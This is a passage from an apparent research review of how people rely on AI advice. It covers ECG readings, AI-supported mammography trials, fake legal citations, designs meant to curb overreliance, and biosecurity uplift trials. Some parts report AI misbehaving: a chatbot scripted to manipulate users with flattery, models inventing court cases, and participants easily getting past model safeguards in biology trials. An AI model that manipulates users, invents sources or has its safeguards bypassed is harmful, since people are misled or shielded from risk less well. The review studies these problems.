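Doctors in hospitals seem to catch more of these errors. Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004) found in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* that the doctor who ordered the ECG had not corrected the wrong reading in 92 of 382 patients (24%). Lindow and colleagues cite a later hospital study that found 15%.

Some of the Swedish doctors would have misread the ECG without the computer, so the 47% doesn't measure how often it misled them. Lindow and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which trainee doctors read 57% of ECGs correctly working alone and 48% when the computer gave them a wrong reading. Most of the trainees' errors on the ECGs with wrong computer readings would therefore have happened anyway.

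The Swedish study also can't show whether the doctors did better or worse than the computer, because the researchers looked up the doctors' decisions only where the computer was wrong. At the observed rate, the doctors would have corrected about 47 of the computer's 89 errors. But if they also wrongly overturned more than about 5% of its 899 correct readings, they made the results worse overall.

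Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025), in *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, had a record of every change that doctors at a Los Angeles hospital made to 159,630 computer reports, but did not know which changes were right. Doctors altered 42% of reports in 2011–2012 and 18% in 2023, with some rises in between. The software improved over those years, but the doctors may also have become less careful, and either could explain the fall. Doctors with less than 15 years' experience changed 25% of reports, compared with 42% among those with 16 to 23 years. This fits the experiments in which novices accepted more advice, although the rate fell again to 28% among the most senior doctors.

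### Breast screening in Sweden and Germany

The best results from everyday use come from breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results of MASAI, a randomised trial within Sweden's national screening programme. About 106,000 women had either standard double reading or reading with AI support. The AI scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

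According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper from July 2026, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared, was 98.5% both with and without AI.

Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more of them is not always a benefit. A better test of whether screening misses dangerous tumours is the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a clear mammogram. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The 12% reduction could be due to chance, but the trial established that the rate with AI was not meaningfully higher.

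The German PRAIM study was larger but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on 463,094 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists found cancer in 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and they called back slightly fewer women for further tests in the AI group. The 119 radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed in other ways.

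Both programmes limited the damage that misjudged advice could do. In MASAI, a radiologist still read every mammogram, so a woman whose score was too low had one reader instead of two. In PRAIM, the AI flagged a suspicious area only after the radiologist had judged the mammogram normal, as Science News' *AI helps doctors detect more breast cancer in the largest real-world study* describes. The radiologist had by then searched the whole image and only had to look again at one spot. *PRAIM Studie* adds that the second radiologist saw the AI's results only if they also chose to use it, so an error by the AI did not always reach both readers.

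PRAIM's protection was weaker in the other direction, because the AI also labelled the least suspicious mammograms "normal" in the radiologists' worklist before anyone had read them. This could encourage radiologists to look at them more quickly. Neither study tested these features separately, so it is only a reasonable guess that they explain the good results.

Radiologists in another screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, seem to have trusted the AI too little. The AI acted as a third reader, and any mammogram that it or a radiologist flagged went to a group discussion. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the radiologists called back 4.6% of women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged by only one radiologist. Of the women called back, 22% of those flagged by the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by a radiologist. For every 1,000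 flags, that is about ten cancers from the AI and five from a single radiologist, even though the radiologists dismissed a larger share of the AI's flags. The number of cancers among the dismissed cases was unknown at the time because women who were not called back had no further tests. The researchers planned to count the interval cancers later.

None of these programmes let the AI decide alone, so they can't show whether radiologists with AI did worse than the AI would have. Other data provide only hints. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the first radiologists to read the mammograms had detected 44% of the cancers, ten percentage points fewer than Google's system. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested the AI version used in MASAI on Norwegian mammograms. The AI gave its top score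 to 45% of the cancers that turned up between screenings (interval cancers), which makes MASAI's 12% reduction in such cancers look small. Radiologists may have dismissed some correct warnings, but many healthy women also get the top score, so calling back everyone who gets it would cause many false alarms.

### Court filings with invented citations

Lawyers still cite cases that AI invented in court filings, even though they can find out whether a case exists by typing its citation into a free website. Radiologists can't check an answer so easily, because looking harder at a shadow doesn't settle whether it is cancer.

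The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research because their legal research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, and they cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

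*AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, who may not know how to check a citation, but *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800. Those lawyers could easily have checked the material, and the penalty for not doing so could be severe. Being able to check easily evidently helps only if the user suspects that something needs checking.

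These are clear cases of overreliance, but not of assisted underperformance, because the users filed what the model had written.

The database can't give an error rate either, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. The number must be large. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, warns against using such a collection to compare groups. In Lee's tracker, 64% of the entries concern people without a lawyer and 18% concern lawyers, but this doesn't show that lawyers are more careful, since they may have filed fewer documents written with AI.

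The number of new cases in Charlotin's database fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. If that is right, users are seeing fewer invented cases but may be no better at spotting them.

The remaining errors may also be harder for courts to notice. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that had been set aside, or conceded points the client didn't need to give up. A model can also cite a real case for something it doesn't say. Looking up the citation catches none of these mistakes, so the database probably overrepresents the errors that are easiest to find.

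### Where the records and the experiments disagree

The ECG records agree fairly well with the planted-error experiments, since doctors accepted a substantial share of wrong advice in both. The prescribing records differ greatly. Doctors in Seoul followed about 2% of irrelevant alerts, while people judging used cars accepted more than half of the wrong advice they saw.

One explanation is the doctors' experience of thousands of poor alerts. Another is effort. Ignoring an alert is usually the quickest way to finish a prescription, and leaving the printed reading alone is the quickest way to finish with an ECG. The lawyers who left their citations unchecked also did what took least work. In most experiments, accepting and rejecting advice take about the same effort, so the results may not show this influence. Wrong alerts do sometimes persuade, however. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and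 colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which wrong alerts increased prescribing errors.

The screening results can be consistent with the mammography experiment, in which readers with AI found little more than half as many cancers as readers without it. The researchers had picked those cancers because the AI missed them. In the Norwegian data, the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. If readers with AI missed the other 13% at the rate seen in the experiment, they would miss about six of every 100 cancers they used to find. MASAI's net gain was 29 per 100, so AI could have caused that many misses even though the programme found many more cancers overall.

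## Tests of explanations, confidence signals, training and division of labour

Similar people accept different answers when a designer changes how the AI presents its advice, so judgement loss is not a fixed trait of users. But many remedies mainly raise or lower how often people accept advice, whether it is right or wrong. To show that a remedy helps people tell right advice from wrong, a test has to measure how they respond to both.

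### Explanations

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and one or two scans, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. Some worked alone. The others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

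| GPT-4's output | GPT-4 alone | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Right diagnoses accepted | Wrong diagnoses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list (top diagnosis) | 65% | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges cover both correct and incorrect explanations. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant, and GPT-4 alone still outscored every group of radiologists.

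Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning rejected wrong diagnoses more often than those who saw a ranked list, but about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists catch errors therefore fits only the first comparison. Compared with the diagnosis-only group, the step-by-step group mainly accepted more of the right diagnoses, so they were modestly better at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones. This was probably not because they checked each step, since they accepted right diagnoses at least as often when GPT-4's argument was wrong (94%) as when it was right (91%).

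GPT-4 also got one more case right when it reasoned step by step than when it gave a bare diagnosis, which accounts for some of the difference. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted statistically for this, but disappeared when they kept only cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. On those cases, the ranked-list group scored 96%, the step-by-step group 94% and the bare-diagnosis group 90%. The 30% in the table is also uncertain, because GPT-4's step-by-step answers were wrong on only four cases.

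The ranked list of five diagnoses made radiologists worse at telling correct AI outputs from incorrect ones. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list looks complete, so radiologists stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it.

The radiologists did better with explanations than the lay people who judged photographs of moles. When GPT-4V explained its answers, the lay people accepted more of both the right and the wrong ones. Explanations may help most when the reader can easily check them. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested explanations on two kinds of task, finding the shortest path through a network and correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, and full explanations reduced it further. But *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found two studies in which reliance stayed flat despite added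 explanations or better integration into clinical work.

### Confidence signals and warnings

A confidence signal could help people who can't judge an explanation. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested one on 400 people recruited online, who answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Each person answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made half the advice wrong. One version of the advice highlighted words that GPT-4o had given a low probability. Another added a reminder to verify the information, and a third argued for an answer without stating it.

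The table covers cases where the advice contradicted the person's first answer. The last two columns, calculated from the acceptance rates, show how often people would respond correctly to disagreements if the AI were right in half of them or in nine out of ten.

| Version of the advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct responses, AI right in 50% | Correct responses, AI right in 90% |
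|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 55% | 64% |
| With reminder | 71% | 44% | 64% | 70% |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 57% | 53% |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 61% | 59% |

Highlighting mostly made people accept less of the advice. It helped slightly when half of the advice was wrong, but with the more accurate AI it would lower people's scores by 11 points. One likely problem is that a low probability can reflect GPT-4o's choice between two phrasings, which is little evidence of whether the answer is right. Highlighting was also the only version in which people's confidence rose significantly more after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones.

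Surprisingly, the only version that improved discrimination was the reminder, a single sentence that never changed. The evidence is thin. The improvement was barely significant and did not appear in a second task where people estimated the number of objects in a picture, and the reminder did not significantly raise scores on the logic questions. People who use a chatbot every day would probably stop reading it, as doctors do with prescribing alerts.

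Stating confidence in the whole answer may work better. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing people the AI's confidence made them slightly better at relying on it when it was right and not when it was wrong. Asking them to reflect on their own confidence made little difference. One study covered by *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that showing clinicians an AI's certainty improved their diagnoses overall. But they did worse when the AI was highly certain, possibly because they stopped checking.

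Warnings can also appear during a conversation. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 Americans planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that the researchers had scripted to manipulate them, for example through flattery. A second AI watched the conversation. When it showed warnings at the moment of manipulation, people followed 53.7% of the chatbot's manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7% without warnings. The study didn't score other recommendations, so people may have become warier of all advice. They were no better at flagging manipulative messages, which also suggests general caution.

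Qazi and colleagues, who ran the Pakistani trial of flawed ChatGPT advice, designed a follow-up that applies such signals to medicine. The follow-up shows 72 doctors trained to use AI advice from ChatGPT-5.1, either alone or with both a figure for the model's baseline accuracy and coloured warnings. A single accuracy figure can help doctors judge how far to trust the model in general, but only a warning that varies from case to case can help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Because doctors see either both additions or neither, the trial can't separate their effects.

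### Forced reflection

Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to do this, which they call cognitive forcing functions. People had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

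When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion and explanation from the start followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those in the forcing conditions. Accuracy on these questions was 8% for the first group, 27% for those in the forcing conditions and 49% for people who had no AI. Forcing therefore reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse than those without AI.

Across all the questions, accuracy was 57% with forcing and 56% without it, while copying every AI suggestion would have scored 75%. The two groups' averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to about 67% on questions where the AI was right. People rejected more wrong suggestions but also used fewer of the right ones, which were three times as common, so the gain and the loss nearly cancelled. Forcing probably made people slightly better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, but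 not enough to matter with an AI this accurate.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) interprets forcing as making people put effort into a decision, with the amount they are willing to put in depending on what they gain from it. This may explain why the participants rated the most effective designs worst. Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than those who don't.

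Later tests give forcing only limited support. In *AI Watchdog*, adding a written reflection to the warnings had no detectable benefit, but the study had only 30 people in each group and could have missed a small one. *AI Watchdog* also cites a 2026 study in which forcing did not reduce the effect of a biased AI on decisions about mental health emergencies.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested a lighter form, in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person and saw the AI's advice only if it contradicted them. They then switched to the AI's answer in 59% of the cases where it was right and 16% of the cases where it was wrong. They seem to have been good at telling right advice from wrong when they had to confront a disagreement, but they did not perform significantly differently overall from people shown the advice in other ways.

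### Training

Little direct evidence supports training. Neither the Pakistani trial nor the study of law students included an untrained group. Educational interventions covered by *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* did not change how much participants trusted AI. In two studies, people's knowledge about AI had no effect on their decisions or made them worse. Telling clinicians how well a system performs did increase their trust, but greater trust makes them readier to accept advice without helping them identify a wrong answer.

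Practice with feedback is more promising than a lecture. It sharply reduced reliance on bad advisers in the question-answering experiments, though it mostly taught people how much to trust a particular adviser.

### Answering separately before comparing

Goh and colleagues found that doctors with GPT-4 scored 16 points below GPT-4 alone. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether a better workflow would close this gap, reusing the earlier trial's cases and marking scheme. They gave 70 American doctors a version of GPT-4 instructed to work as a colleague. The doctor and the model each analysed the case. The model then produced a table showing where they agreed and disagreed, with a short criticism of each diagnosis. The doctor could question the model before giving a final answer.

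One group of doctors wrote their own answers before seeing GPT-4's analysis, and another group saw the analysis first. The first group scored 75% on average on their own and 82% after seeing the analysis. The second group scored 85%, and GPT-4 alone averaged 87%. The difference between GPT-4 and the doctors using it was not statistically significant, but the researchers marked only 30 of GPT-4's answers, so doctors using GPT-4 may still do worse than GPT-4 alone.

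Much of the improvement may have come from better prompting. Doctors pasted in the whole case, and the instructions made GPT-4 give the diagnoses, evidence and next steps that the graders were looking for. The doctors also had more experience with chatbots. Only 8% had never used one, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. Everett and colleagues did not measure how often doctors accepted right and wrong suggestions, so we can't tell whether they got better at telling them apart. Among doctors who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. With a model this good, scores could improve like this if doctors simply became more willing to accept its advice.

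Having the doctor answer first also had an unexpected effect on GPT-4's analysis, because the model saw the doctor's answers along with the case and did not disregard them as instructed. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in GPT-4's own list 48% of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when GPT-4 went first. A doctor who takes this agreement as independent confirmation is double-counting evidence, like the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment. A simple fix would be to generate GPT-4's analysis before it receives the doctor's answers, and show the analysis to the doctor only after they have answered.

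### An assistant that listens to the consultation

The Spanish simulation of a live diagnostic assistant allows a clearer test of whether doctors could tell right suggestions from wrong ones, because the researchers also recorded the suggestions that doctors couldn't see. When the assistant's leading diagnosis was right, doctors gave the same diagnosis in 64% of consultations when it was hidden and 82% when they could see it. When it was wrong, seeing it raised agreement by a similar amount, 17 percentage points. The assistant therefore seems to have made doctors follow it more without making them better at telling when it was right.

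This still helped, because the assistant was right more often than it was wrong. Doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations, up from 65%. The benefit was largest on the hardest cases, but doctors did slightly worse with the assistant on the easiest ones. One of the study's three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

Doctors still appear to have rejected too many correct suggestions. In the 140 consultations where they could see the suggestions, the assistant's leading diagnosis was right in 89. Doctors put the same diagnosis first in 73 of these, and were right in six of the 51 consultations where the assistant was wrong. Their first diagnosis was therefore right in 79 consultations, ten fewer than the assistant's. In a separate analysis, Cusacovich and colleagues found no significant difference between the assisted doctors and the assistant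 alone.

Better answers on difficult simulated cases may not lead to better results for ordinary patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial with 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had help from a language model and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the difference could be due to chance. Failures were so rare in both groups that even good advice could have prevented only a few.

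### Giving AI and radiologists separate tasks

If people can't reliably tell which answers to accept, an organisation can arrange the work so that they have to make fewer of these judgements. Rajpurkar and Topol argued for this in a 2025 editorial, which RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes. They say that radiologists don't know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves, so giving both the same task combines the weaknesses of each. They propose three arrangements:

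- The AI does the early work, such as summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- The radiologist interprets the scan, and the AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- A system sorts the cases, leaving some to the AI, some to a radiologist and the rest to both.

A hospital could switch between them, for example by using the AI first for overnight chest X-rays and the doctor first when teaching trainees.

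A hospital can set one rule for dividing cases between the AI and radiologists, and test it in advance. Radiologists then no longer have to decide case by case whether to trust the AI, though they get no better at telling when it is right. Calculations from the chest X-ray experiment support such a rule. The Swedish screening trial partly used one, but a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial is not evidence for letting the AI clear scans alone.

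The other two arrangements separate the tasks less than they appear to. A radiologist who starts from an AI summary of the patient's records may never learn that the summary left out an earlier cancer. Checking it would mean reading the records, which is the work the AI was supposed to save.

The teammate trial also weakens the case for separating doctors' work from the AI's, since doctors who worked on the same cases as the AI came close to its score. Shared work may therefore fail because it is poorly designed rather than because people can't do it well. But the trial used written cases and a chatbot that discussed its reasons, so its results may have little bearing on radiologists who see only a probability beside a scan.

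In practice, an AI's accuracy can also fall after a hospital has decided which cases to give it, for instance when it buys a new scanner. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* describes an experiment in which an AI became less reliable over four blocks of cases. Only 12.5% of the 48 participants reported noticing. When asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said it had become less reliable. These participants saw the AI's advice on every case, whereas nobody would be looking at the cases an AI handled alone. A hospital that separated the roles would need radiologists to regularly read a random sample of those cases without seeing the AI's answers.

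Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes to test their proposal by measuring accuracy and patient outcomes, with the results shared openly. They also call for a way to certify AI systems for clinical use that goes beyond the safety checks of the US Food and Drug Administration.

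## Biology trials that measure how much AI helps novices and experts

Most biology trials are uplift trials, which compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. A few also test the model alone, which can show whether people fail to use some of its help.

### Novices answering written questions

Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 novices. Ten had studied subjects such as English, philosophy or political science. Over two months, these ten answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did a single coding or long-form task, with or without models. The study had eight sets of tasks, and the longest tasks took up to 13 hours. Participants with access to models could use several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini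 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

The novices' accuracy rose about three and a half times with AI, from about 5% to just over 17% after statistical adjustment. Zhang and colleagues describe the assisted novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI models, while experts without models scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may make the novices look better than they are relative to experts.

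The models often did better still without the novices. The table gives four of the tests.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

On the first test, novices scored about half as high as the models alone and lower than the experts, who scored 32.5%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, the novices beat the best model; the average model scored only 10.7%.

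The scoring makes the first gap look larger than the underlying loss of accuracy. Each question on that test lists several statements, and an answer earns a full mark only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Suppose there are five statements and a model judges each correctly 87% of the time. If errors are independent, it gets the whole question right 50% of the time. A user who lowers the accuracy on each statement by 11 points, to 76%, gets the whole question right half as often, or 25% of the time.

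### Judgement or elicitation

Zhang and colleagues give some evidence that the novices misjudged the models' answers. People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which could be because the models were usually right and people lost marks by overruling them. But it could also be because people defer more readily when an answer is clearly good.

In 83.1% of cases, novices with models tried to verify what the models told them, and in 51.9% they expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. (These percentages fit a total of 77, more than the number of participants, so some people are probably counted once for each set of tasks.) Checking is normally good practice, but it helps less when the person can't tell which of two conflicting answers is better, and it can then lead them to drop a right answer.

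The novices' confidence was a poor guide to when they should overrule a model. Answers they gave with 100% confidence scored about 45% on average with models and 35% without, so Peng and colleagues' safe rule of overruling the other party only when certain would not have protected them.

Elicitation probably explains part of the shortfall too, since novices could lose marks by asking a weaker model. Members of the public with medical questions often left out symptoms, but someone with a written multiple-choice question can give the model the whole text. The higher model-alone scores seem to belong to the best model on each test, and on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices did as well as the average model. Someone who picked a model at random and copied its answers would also score below the best model on average, without misjudging any answers.

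The scores of novices with AI rose over time on most tests, while the scores of people with only the internet barely changed. A user who pasted in the question and copied the reply would have got most of the benefit within minutes. The slow rise suggests people took a while to get good answers or to accept them, but the averages can't show which.

Researchers could use the study's records to separate the two causes, as Bean and colleagues did with medical conversations, but the main results don't do so. The platform recorded every request to a model, and participants wrote down their best guess as they went, every 30 minutes according to Scale AI, which ran the study with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

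### Weaknesses of the written tests

Only ten participants answered most of the written questions, and a different ten might have used the models much better or worse. Some participants also had experience testing models or writing prompts, so they were novices in biology but not in using AI.

The exception in the novices' favour is doubtful. A few participants found questions from Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench online. Zhang and colleagues asked them not to look at the answers and stopped collecting data for Humanity's Last Exam early. Even if everyone complied, the novices could search the web and consult several models for a long time, whereas the models alone had to answer in a single attempt. The result may reflect the extra time and tools rather than the novices' judgement.

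A blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, objects that 17% is still a low score and that the only task to test dual-use abilities, meaning those with both peaceful and harmful uses, gave the noisiest results. The first objection is weaker than it sounds, because experts scored only between 22% and 33% on the three tests whose expert scores appear above or in the same results. (On the pathogen test they scored 31%.)

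The second problem is more serious. On the long virology task, which came closest to real planning, people with models scored 53.4% and people without them scored 58.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups were given the key scientific paper, so much of the work was reading it rather than finding it. The researchers also accidentally left out a required part of the participants' instructions. The task is therefore poor evidence on whether models help with such planning.

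Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. That figure counts participants who gave no indication of difficulty, which would include anyone who met a refusal and didn't mention it.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested whether such gains carry over to physical work. They gave 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, five laboratory tasks that together modelled a workflow of concern to biosecurity researchers. The novices received safety training and four hours of training in using language models, but no instruction in the laboratory work. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks.

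Only 4 of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Numbers this small provide little evidence about modest effects. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, an account by the organisation that ran the trial, notes that one or two lucky participants could change the result. Two more successes would have put the model group ahead.

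Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates than the trial found, about 19% without models and 40% with them. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% without models and 27% with them. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

On less demanding measures, people with models did better, with higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was 68.8% with models against 55.3% without, which narrowly missed statistical significance. On that task, the model group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The researchers also pooled all the tasks and estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That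 range includes both a small harm and a large benefit, but they put the probability of some benefit at about 86%.

Hong and colleagues designed the analysis behind these estimates after seeing how few people had finished. The tasks are also hard to compare, because participants chose which to attempt and had to pass some before starting others. Still, the results are consistent enough that the trial shouldn't be read as showing that models didn't help.

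As the weeks passed, participants who had models came to think them less helpful, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped. Only one task had enough successes to test whether heavier users did better, and they were not significantly more likely to succeed at it. If poor elicitation was the problem, using the models more did not solve it.

### Telling bad advice from failed laboratory work

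A novice who fails in the laboratory may have had a bad plan, or a good plan and poor technique. Counting only final successes doesn't distinguish these failures, so poor technique can hide a real improvement in planning. Suppose a model raises the share of novices with a workable plan from 40% to 60%, but only 15% of those with a workable plan can carry it out. Completion then rises from 6% to 9%, a difference that a trial with about 76 people in each group would almost certainly miss.

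Hong and colleagues examined one planning step, in which participants had to request materials. Participants with models made their first requests sooner but were no more likely to request the right materials. The models often gave wrong answers on this step.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts and laboratory notebooks from one task to find where the model group had gone wrong. In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people requested materials, and 56 of these requested the right ones. Only 12 succeeded at the task, so nearly everyone seemed to have a good plan, and most seemed to lack the skill to carry it out.

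The notebooks told a different story. Many participants had requested several options, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones.

| | People in the model group |
|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right ones in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have succeeded and 17 had a workable one. Among everyone with a workable plan, 12 of 29 succeeded, or 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implied. Poor technique alone therefore can't explain most of the failures. Some of the 31 might have failed even with a good plan, though, so better advice would not necessarily have led them to succeed.

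These counts cover only the people with models, so they don't show whether the internet group planned better or worse. They also don't show how often a model gave the right plan and the user chose another, which leaves it unclear how much of the problem was judgement loss. Because this part of the task is done entirely on a computer, researchers could give it to the models alone and measure the gap directly.

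Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. If all 60 people had started from a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have succeeded at this task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory. But it suggests that the trial's result depends heavily on which models the participants had.

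One of the trial's leaders writes in an article for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that such a trial measures the model's ability and the participants' skill in using it together. Nobody yet knows whether it overstates or understates the effect in the real world. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running. The article proposes running large trials about twice a year to check what the cheaper automated tests seem to show. This trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as developing a major biology benchmark, but according to the article, skilled staff are scarcer than money.

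An earlier laboratory pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, had ten participants and also found no significant difference. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), compares Zhang and colleagues' result with Hong and colleagues' and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. The recount slightly weakens this natural interpretation, because some of the problems in the laboratory trial were in digital analysis, which the models did badly.

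### Trained biologists

Early trials found that AI helped neither experts nor novices much. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 people with doctorates and 50 students did written tasks with or without GPT-4. With GPT-4, the experts' answers scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and the students' scored 0.25 points higher, but neither gain was statistically significant. A RAND trial from the same year also found no significant difference between plans made with and without a model, but its participants used public models that often refused to help.

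Training in biology doesn't always protect people from false answers. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, Esvelt (2025) asked biologists with graduate training to predict the consequences of a biological risk that was new to them. Those with a language model did slightly worse than those without one. The study was small and the difference could easily be chance, but the model's false statements misled many participants. Despite their training in biology, they weren't experts on this question, so they were partly in the position of novices.

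Anthropic ran a larger trial in 2026, reported in the system card (a document describing a model's tests and safeguards) for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or defence, had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology task. Those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet averaged 0.37. Markers also checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail.

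| | Protocols | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The last two rows compare biologists using the model with the model alone, which most uplift trials don't do. The model alone did about as well, and its protocols scored at or above the middle of the range for assisted biologists. With so few protocols, the difference of 0.3 failures is far too small to count as assisted underperformance. But there is no sign that a doctorate in biology and 16 hours of work improved the average result. In the formula for the assisted score, the amount the biologists repaired seems to have roughly equalled the amount they spoiled.

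The best biologist had two critical failures, fewer than the three to five in each of the model's own attempts. No participant wrote a complete protocol. Anthropic adds that a large gap would remain between writing even a perfect protocol and carrying it out.

The groups are not fully comparable. The biologists with Opus 4.5 could spread their 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had three days. The shorter window might explain why people with the newer Opus 4.6 had more critical failures, or the difference could be chance. The internet-only group in the newer trial had just six people.

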